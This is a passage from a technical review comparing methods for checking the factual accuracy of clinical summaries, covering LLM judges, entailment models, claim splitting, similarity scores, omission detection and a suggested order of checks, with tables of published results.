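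Model judges do best when the evidence is short. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and the model DeepSeek-v4-flash each rated 70 pairs of clinical claims and quoted passages on how well the passage supported the claim. In the published counts, the model was never more lenient than either person, and being too strict is the safer mistake.

| Study | What the judge checked | Judge against people | People against each other |
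|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, claims | LLM summaries against health records | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Chung and colleagues, sentences | LLM summaries against health records | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Munnangi and colleagues | facts against clinical notes, and the reverse | precision 0.86, recall 0.96 | kappa 0.67 |
| Stenzl and colleagues | summaries against abstracts | kappa 0.67 | kappa 0.43 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | clinical claims against quotes | kappa 0.81 and 0.86 | kappa 0.85 |

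In the study by Munnangi and colleagues, precision matters most for safety. Clinicians rejected 14% of the pairs that GPT-4o judged to be supported.

### Does splitting improve accuracy?

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran the fullest test in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They compared three ways of splitting a text against leaving it whole, using several models as the checker. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each combination.

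| Texts | Checker | No splitting | Worst split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and hurts strong ones. The second row fits this well, but the last row fits only in part, since the best split raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy by two points (although its F1 score fell). Their explanation for the pattern is a trade-off. If *A* is the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, splitting changes the result by

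*A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the chance that a search for evidence on the whole text goes wrong, and *E* is the combined chance of error from splitting the text and searching for each part. Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 10%. A weak checker that improves from 0.75 on the whole to 0.90 on the parts gains, with a result of 0.81 instead of 0.71. A strong one that improves only from 0.88 to 0.92 loses slightly, with 0.83 instead of 0.84.

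A further experiment varied the length of the text and the number of pieces it was split into. For single statements, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of nine statements, the score rose from 0.62 with no splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Splitting helped most when there were no more pieces than sentences.

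Hu and colleagues also sorted the splitting errors into types: omitted context, vague claims, needless fragments and altered meaning. When they had a model look for these errors and redo the split, the FActScore method with GPT-4o-mini improved from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers, slightly better than not splitting. Much of the harm therefore came from bad splits rather than splitting itself.

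Their checkers had to search Wikipedia or Google for evidence, so each extra claim added another chance to find the wrong page. This is less of a problem when checking a discharge summary if the source is short enough for the checker to read in full. Tang and colleagues tested this in *MiniCheck* (2024) by giving the checker the source document with each claim. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost, so they advise against it until it shows a clear benefit. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop in accuracy when every part must be supported, and suggests that non-essential claims that are hard to verify cause it.

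Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that the pieces are often the wrong size for the checker. One checker, based on Llama 7B, was most confident with claims containing two facts rather than one. They trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, using the checker's confidence as the reward, and accuracy was 0.12 higher (on a 0 to 1 scale) than with fixed splitting instructions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trained a splitter to suit its checker. Its method had the highest average balanced accuracy of those compared (71.37%), though others did better on some datasets. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims with numbers, splitting helped mostly where the evidence partly supported a claim and partly contradicted it. A claim that names the right drug but the wrong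 dose would fit that description.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute the conflicting results to how evidence is matched to claims. They split news rumours from Twitter into parts and gave them to the model Qwen3-14B. When each part came with its own evidence, selected by people, the F1 score rose from 0.564 to 0.627. Repeating the same evidence for every part gave no significant gain, and on another dataset it lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. The improvement to 0.627 also depended on people's verdicts for each part. With matched evidence but no verdicts, the score was 0.549, lower than without splitting, so good evidence for each claim wasn't enough, at least with this model.

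These results favour checking sentence by sentence and splitting further only when there is a reason to. The sentence-by-sentence check in Hobbs and Hinson's system caught errors in news summaries that faster checkers missed. VeriFact did slightly better with sentences than with smaller claims, though its sentence version also had more evidence to work with, because a retrieved sentence contains about 2.2 times as much information as a retrieved claim. Checking smaller claims also creates more chances for a false alarm on a faithful summary.

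*uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compromise of this sort for clinical summaries. An entailment model scores each sentence. The system keeps the sentence if the support probability is high and removes it if the combined neutral and contradiction probability is high. If neither is high, it splits the sentence and deletes the unsupported pieces. In difficult cases, doctors preferred the resulting summaries six times as often as those from an earlier GPT-4 method.

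However, deleting a wrong dose is risky because it would leave "start apixaban twice daily" with no dose. A later step in the system restores missing information, but it uses embeddings to decide what is missing. The source sentence with the 5 mg dose would probably be so similar to what remains in the summary that the system would count it as covered.

### What LLM judges achieve and cost

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that measured how often a judge agreed with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The rate can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

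How well a model judges answers also depends on the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had frontier models grade answers to diagnostic cases. On one set, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, compared with 77% agreement among physicians. On another, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians 28% to 30% of the time, and Gemini 68%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Grading a diagnosis takes more judgement than checking a dose, so these figures probably understate how well the models would check facts.

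Two strong judges can also disagree sharply about hallucinations. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of 1,000 summaries by a small model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. On a sample of cases where the two disagreed, human annotators sided with Claude 84% of the time and with GPT-5.2 38% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave high marks even to summaries with small factual errors.

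Smaller models make more mistakes when checking single sentences. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their sources. Qwen3-32B disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 28.6%. Larger models miss errors too, as GPT-4o-mini did in Sinha's test and the much newer GPT-6 Astra did in Do Rosario and Atef's.

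The main argument for using judges is that they are much cheaper than clinicians. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of health records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians, and its ratings agreed strongly with theirs (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But ratings of overall quality can be accurate on average even if the judge misses a wrong dose. Checking every claim takes people far longer than rating a summary. The clinicians who labelled VeriFact's data spent 1,618 hours on nearly 40,000 verdicts, about two and a half minutes each. At that rate, a clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 claims in one summary.

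At the prices Do Rosario and Atef reported, checking 30 claims would cost about 27 cents with GPT-6 Astra and a fraction of a cent with Jev, the small decision model they tested. Long evidence would raise the cost. VeriFact, for example, gives the judge up to 50 facts per claim.

### How similar, or is it supported?

LLM judges can fail in the same way as embeddings if they are asked how similar two texts are. Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025), in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, asked four small open models to score the similarity of pairs of radiology reports out of 10, focusing on technical content. In some pairs the reports were identical. In others, Llama 3.1 had reversed a negation, for example by changing "back muscle spasm" to "no back muscle spasm".

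| Model | Identical reports | One negation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 8.7 |

Llama 3.1 was the most sensitive to the changes, but Pearson and colleagues report that it still gave a score of 8 or more to a change like the one to the muscle spasm. Llama 2 and BioMistral barely distinguished a reversed finding from an exact copy, and they sometimes described differences that didn't exist. The altered reports were also less subtle than intended. Two of the three published examples contain a second reversal, such as reporting nerve compression that the original had ruled out, so the scores stayed high even when two findings had changed.

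The researchers then used a separate program to extract the medical terms from both reports. For each term that appeared in both, Llama 3.1 had to answer whether the two reports used it in the "same" or a "different" context. A formula combined the answers with penalties for missing and extra terms. On 115 pairs of reports by junior and senior radiologists, the result matched the radiologists' own similarity score, rounded to a whole number, 67% of the time. When Llama 3.1 gave the score directly, it matched 43% of the time, less often than counting shared words did (57%).

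The change of question probably explains only part of the gain. The term extractor and the penalties also contributed, and the researchers adjusted the penalties to fit the radiologists' scores. Comparing the extracted terms by cosine similarity, without using Llama, already matched 55% of the time.

The wording of the instruction also seems to matter a great deal. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the same model upheld far more of the suspected errors when given a looser instruction. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns in its introduction that judgement formats fail in different ways, and that agreement with experts may depend on the prompt and the criteria as well as the model.

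But the choice of model can matter just as much when the question stays the same. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed about a quarter of the summaries they judged. In tests by Hu and colleagues, MiniCheck scored 25 points higher than AlignScore on the same unsplit claims, while the best way of splitting them changed either checker's score by only about two or three points.

The choice of question still deserves attention first, because a better model can't make up for the wrong question. Even a perfect judge could rightly give a similarity score of 9 out of 10 to two long reports that differ by a single "no". If asked whether the source supports "no back muscle spasm", the same judge would have to say no. None of these researchers asked a current frontier model both questions about the same reports, so we don't know how much of the gap remains with the best models.

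## Which combination of checks suits a high-stakes summary?

No single check catches every kind of error, so a high-stakes summary needs several. The evidence best supports using a model that checks each summary sentence against its source passage. Rules for doses, drug names and negations can supplement this model, and omissions need a separate search. Embedding similarity helps find the source passages, but it shouldn't determine whether a sentence passes.

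### One planted error at a time

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so the most useful studies run several kinds of check on the same texts. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) does this with 889 minimal pairs. Annotators took summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and made the smallest edit that would introduce one error. The researchers assigned the type of error for 693 pairs and let annotators choose it for the other 196.

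Six types of error change an action, an entity (including a quantity) or a circumstance such as a time or place, using either material from the article or something new. A seventh type covers pronouns and other references that point to the wrong thing. In one pair, the value of seized drugs changes from $105 million to $250 million, although the 250 in the article is the weight of some cocaine in kilograms.

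The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) for the 693 pairs. BERTScore represents similarity checks because Ma and colleagues didn't test sentence embeddings. SummaC and DAE are entailment checks, and QAFactEval is a question-answering check.

| Type of error | BERTScore | SummaC | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action, from the article | 0.552 | 0.534 | 0.604 | 0.667 |
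| Wrong action, new | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.587 | 0.735 |
| Wrong entity, from the article | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Wrong entity, new | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| Wrong circumstance, from the article | 0.510 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.713 |
| Wrong circumstance, new | 0.524 | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.739 |
| Wrong reference | 0.553 | 0.501 | 0.608 | 0.582 |
| All | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.637 | 0.715 |

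QAFactEval did best on every error type except wrong references, and it had a large lead on wrong entities, the type closest to a wrong drug or dose. BUMP has no category for negation. A reversed negation would probably count as a wrong action, and QAFactEval and both entailment checks did worse on wrong actions than on wrong entities.

BERTScore gave the altered summary a lower score than the original in 81.4% of pairs, yet its AUROC was barely above chance. Adding an error usually lowers the score a little, but scores vary much more from one summary to the next, so BERTScore can't reliably show whether a single new note contains an error.

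All the AUROCs are probably too low, because some of the original summaries were unfaithful but still counted as correct. The checks are also old, so QAFactEval's lead is weak evidence of how it would compare with the entailment models of 2026. In You and Guo's medical test, a single prompt to GPT-4o beat QAFactEval on two of three datasets.

### The same facts in different words

A check must also accept correct rewordings. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve the facts, including paraphrasing, shortening, swapping in synonyms and adding logically equivalent negations (changing "the patient is stable" to "the patient is not unstable"). The sources were science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers, averaging 5,200 to 16,341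 tokens. The researchers used embeddings to find the source sentences closest to each summary sentence, then scored the match with six checkers.

None of the six checks was consistent. UniEval, which frames evaluation as yes-or-no questions, handled the equivalent negations badly on all three kinds of text. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed under most edits, but it had trouble with negations in the legal summaries. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased, negated or shortened. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports a similar problem in clinical text, where a medical entailment model treated "no risk" and "low acute risk" as a contradiction in an answer that otherwise rated as correct, though some clinicians would want that difference flagged.

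The low scores for the unaltered summaries are more worrying. Experts wrote these summaries, so the stories should support most of what they state. But AlignScore gave them an average of 0.10 out of 1 when given single source sentences, and 0.24 when also given the two neighbouring sentences on each side. Even with an average of 0.24, fewer than half the summaries can have scored above 0.5, so a check with that threshold would flag most of them.

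More context also raised the scores on the court judgments, from 0.47 to 0.60 for MiniCheck and from 0.36 to 0.64 for AlignScore. Mujahid and colleagues treat this as an improvement, which it is for faithful summaries, but they had no human labels and didn't test whether unfaithful summaries scored higher too. They also relied on GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its rewrites, which it may not always have done.

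### Clinicians' ratings of hospital summaries

*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compared checks on real patient records. A model trained on hospital notes summarised the stays of 29 patients with HIV. Six clinicians then judged every condition, drug and action in the 245 summary sentences and found mistakes in 18% of these items: 11% had wrong details, 4% weren't in the notes and 3% lacked an important detail. The clinicians rated 57% of the wrong details as critical.

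The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the share of mistakes in a sentence. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence, given the source.

| Method | Correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Share of words copied from the source | 0.457 |
| Entailment | 0.453 |
| BERTScore | 0.482 |
| BARTScore | 0.539 |
| Best combination of methods | 0.583 |

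Entailment did no better than counting copied words. The summariser copied about 95% of its words from the notes, so its errors tended to appear where it departed from them. On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the standard BARTScore fell to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. LLMs rephrase more than this model, so the results on these sentences are probably a better guide to current summaries.

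Copied text can also be wrong. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, and a similarity check would give that line a perfect score even though the patient was gravely ill by then.

Combining methods helped only slightly. Adams and colleagues got the 0.583 by taking the best of 255 combinations tried on the same 245 sentences, so it is probably optimistic. None of the methods could detect missing details. Giving the methods less source text helped more than combining them. They agreed best with clinicians when given a few relevant source sentences, and one variant had a correlation of −0.17 when given the whole record. Chung and colleagues found that an LLM judge instead did better with more facts from the record, perhaps because it copes better with long evidence.

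### Newer comparisons

MedFabric is the only one of the medical benchmarks that tests embeddings, an entailment model and an LLM judge on the same single-word errors. The embeddings scored 41% to 48% macro F1. An entailment model given the correct passage reached 56.6%, and GPT-4o given the same passage reached 91.3%. The entailment model was general-purpose, so a 2026 checker might come closer to GPT-4o.

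GPT-4o's advantage depended on having the right passage. Kwok and colleagues found that its score fell to 60.2% with no passage and 47.2% with a wrong one. The score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 71.1% with the right passage to 35.0% with a wrong one. A better judge therefore can't make up for a search that fails to find the right passage.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting an answer into claims with asking a model for one overall score. The test used 100 questions with five answers each, from a correct paraphrase to one with errors throughout, and measured how well each method ranked the answers by severity (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect ranking). The score was 0.86 when Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers itself and 0.94 when it only split them into claims for an entailment model to check. This fits the finding by Hu and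 colleagues that splitting helps weaker checkers, but ranking answers by the number of errors is easier than noticing one wrong dose.

Omissions need a different procedure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also audited the three scribes, tested LLM judges on 495 clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Of these notes, 293 had one fact removed and 202 had something added or altered. Eight versions of a standard judge scored the added or altered notes below their correct counterparts 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Without the counterpart for comparison, the best of the scored versions flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones.

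The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. A pipeline using this method caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure and room to reason caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The thresholds also had to be reset for real scribe notes.

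Checks also differ in how well they show a doctor where the error is. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested this on 295 medical texts with planted errors. An entailment model that scored each clause separately ranked a clause containing the error first 62.0% of the time, against 41.7% for a clause picked at random. A system that broke the text into triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them, reached 39.3%, barely above its own chance level of 36.0%.

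### How the four approaches compare

In the table, "measured" means that someone has tested this kind of check on this kind of error, though often in news or research text. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from how the method works or from a related test. The catch rates for LLM judges come from MedFabric, where the judge read short answers whole.

| | Similarity | Entailment | Question answering | Claim-level with an LLM judge |
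|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | weak (measured) | better than similarity (inferred), with false alarms on equivalent negations (measured) | weak without yes-or-no questions (inferred) | 58.8% caught (measured) |
| Wrong dose | weak (inferred) | strong after training on such errors (measured) | strong if a question asks for the dose (inferred) | 76.5% caught (measured) |
| Entity substitution | some signal (measured) | AUROC 0.58 to 0.70 with older models (measured) | AUROC 0.78 (measured) | 66.2% caught (measured) |
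| Role reversal | weak (measured) | misses some swaps (measured) | strong if the question includes the action (inferred) | strong if each claim keeps drug and action together (inferred) |
| Omission | none (measured with BERTScore) | none (measured) | only with questions written from the source (inferred) | 25% to 37% caught if the judge lists the source's facts first (measured) |
| Cost | 58 texts a second on a laptop (measured) | 4 texts a second on a laptop (measured) | 30 seconds a summary on a graphics processor (measured) | under 1 cent to 27 cents for 30 claims (inferred from prices) |
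| Explainability | shows the closest passage only (inferred) | finds the clause better than chance (measured) | shows both answers (inferred), but often blames correct words (measured) | shows the claim and its evidence (inferred) |

Question answering looks strong on names, but it is slow and its best result comes from 2022. Giving an LLM judge the same fixed questions about every drug keeps the main advantage of question answering without the pipeline. LLM judges are weakest on negation and omission, so a second kind of check could add most there.

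### Checks for one kind of error

A program can check some details without a language model making the final decision. For doses, it has to find each number and its unit, convert the units to a common one, link the result to the right drug and compare it with the source. Converting units lets "apixaban 5000 mcg" match "apixaban 5 mg". Without the linking step, the program would pass BUMP's $250 million, because the article contains a 250. A summary that says "10 mg of apixaban a day" is faithful to 5 mg twice daily, but the program will flag it unless it multiplies the dose by the frequency. Because of false alarms like this, the number rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system rejected more supported claims than unsupported ones.

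A drug-name check looks up each name in a catalogue that links brands to ingredients, such as RxNorm in the United States. It would match Coumadin with warfarin, and it would flag nifedipine in a note about ibuprofen. But it would pass the discharge note with the drugs exchanged, because both names are in the source. Catching that error means storing the action and the dose with each drug:

| Drug | Source | Summary with the drugs exchanged |
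|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | stop | start, 5 mg twice daily |
| Apixaban | start, 5 mg twice daily | stop |

Every entry now disagrees.

A negation check looks for words such as "no", "denies" and "without" near each symptom or diagnosis, marks the finding as present or absent, and compares the marks in the source with those in the summary. It would catch the missing "no" before "chest pain" but would struggle with "not unstable", "all antibiotics except penicillin" and a disease the patient's father had.

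Scoring each kind of information separately also helps, because correct details elsewhere then can't hide a wrong dose. Developers can do this across a whole collection with a coverage ratio. For negations, the ratio measures how well the presence of a negation in the source predicts whether the summary preserves one, divided by the uncertainty about whether the source contains one. It is 1 if preservation follows the source exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Developers can use the ratio to choose between two summarisers, but it can't show that a particular summary is accurate.

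*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, combines four fixed rules with an LLM that checks claims against guidelines. In a test on 40 claims, the LLM check passed all 20 supported claims and caught 16 of the 20 unsupported ones. Three of the four misses were verdicts of "uncertain", which the system counted as passes. In the fourth, a number in the claim also appeared in the evidence. Flagging "uncertain" verdicts would have caught 19 of the 20, but would also have flagged any supported claim that received one.

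### What a warning system does to 1,000 sentences

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 summary sentences are wrong, and that a check catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of faithful sentences. It finds 16 errors, misses 4, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 faithful sentences. Only 16 of its 65 flags, or about one in four, are right. At 29 sentences a note, the average in the study by Asgari and colleagues, a doctor would see about two flags per note.

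With a second check that has the same rates, the system can flag a sentence if either check does, or only if both do. The results also depend on whether the checks fail on the same sentences. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, three times as high.

| System | Errors caught | Errors missed | Faithful sentences flagged | Share of flags that are right |
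|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Either flags, independent mistakes | 19 | 1 | 96 | 17% |
| Either flags, correlated mistakes | 18 | 2 | 72 | 20% |
| Both flag, independent mistakes | 13 | 7 | 2 | 84% |
| Both flag, correlated mistakes | 14 | 6 | 26 | 36% |

A second check helps only when it catches mistakes the first one misses, and real checks do share some mistakes. In MedFabric, two Qwen models of different sizes failed on 62% and 59% of the pairs. Both failed on 50%, compared with about 37% if their failures had been independent. The models come from the same developer, so checks of different kinds may overlap less. However, checks that rely on the same evidence search will all fail when it returns the wrong passage.

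Requiring a second model to confirm each flag removes most false alarms, and it adds little compute because the second model reads only what the first has flagged. *MAM-AI* (2026), a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used this design to evaluate its answers. Lynx, a hallucination detector, caught almost all hallucinations, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were right. GPT-5, from a different model family, then reviewed the flags and kept only contradictions and unsupported additions. The second check can't catch errors that the first one misses, so the first needs a high catch rate.

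A flag can trigger a rewrite instead of a warning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports 284 confirmed hallucinations in the first drafts and, after automatic correction, 32 final answers with a genuine error, or 1.7% of all answers. The verifier also flagged many correct statements, so some rewrites changed text that was already right.

Doctors aren't a dependable final check either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewing a few flagged sentences shown beside the source lines is less work for them than rereading the note.

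### An order for the checks

These results suggest the following sequence for a clinical summary:

1. Use similarity to find the closest source passages for each summary sentence, and include the sentences around them.
2. Compare drugs, doses, actions and negations by rule.
3. Have an entailment model or LLM judge read each sentence with its passages, and flag anything contradicted, unsupported or uncertain.
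4. Have a model from a different family reread the flags.
5. List the important facts in the source and look for each one in the summary.
6. Show the doctor the remaining flags next to the source lines.

None of these researchers tested the whole sequence on clinical notes. Steps 2 and 3 overlap on purpose because a rule and a language model are likely to fail on different sentences. A team with little money could start with steps 1, 3 and 6.

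Similarity suits step 1 because it can find the right line even when the dose is wrong. It can also spot text on the wrong subject, such as Sinha's swapped answers. A summary sentence with no close passage is worth flagging before any other check runs.

Low similarity can also be a reason not to trust a detector's verdict. Kwok and colleagues gave a detector the correct passage for half of their cases and an unrelated one for the rest. They had it skip cases where the question and passage shared few distinctive words. The average similarity was 0.37 for correct passages and 0.03 for unrelated ones. When the detector skipped half of the cases, its macro F1 on the others rose from 61.0% to 74.2%.

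The wrong passages in that test were easy to recognise because they were about something else. This safeguard wouldn't catch an old note about the same drugs that agrees with the error.
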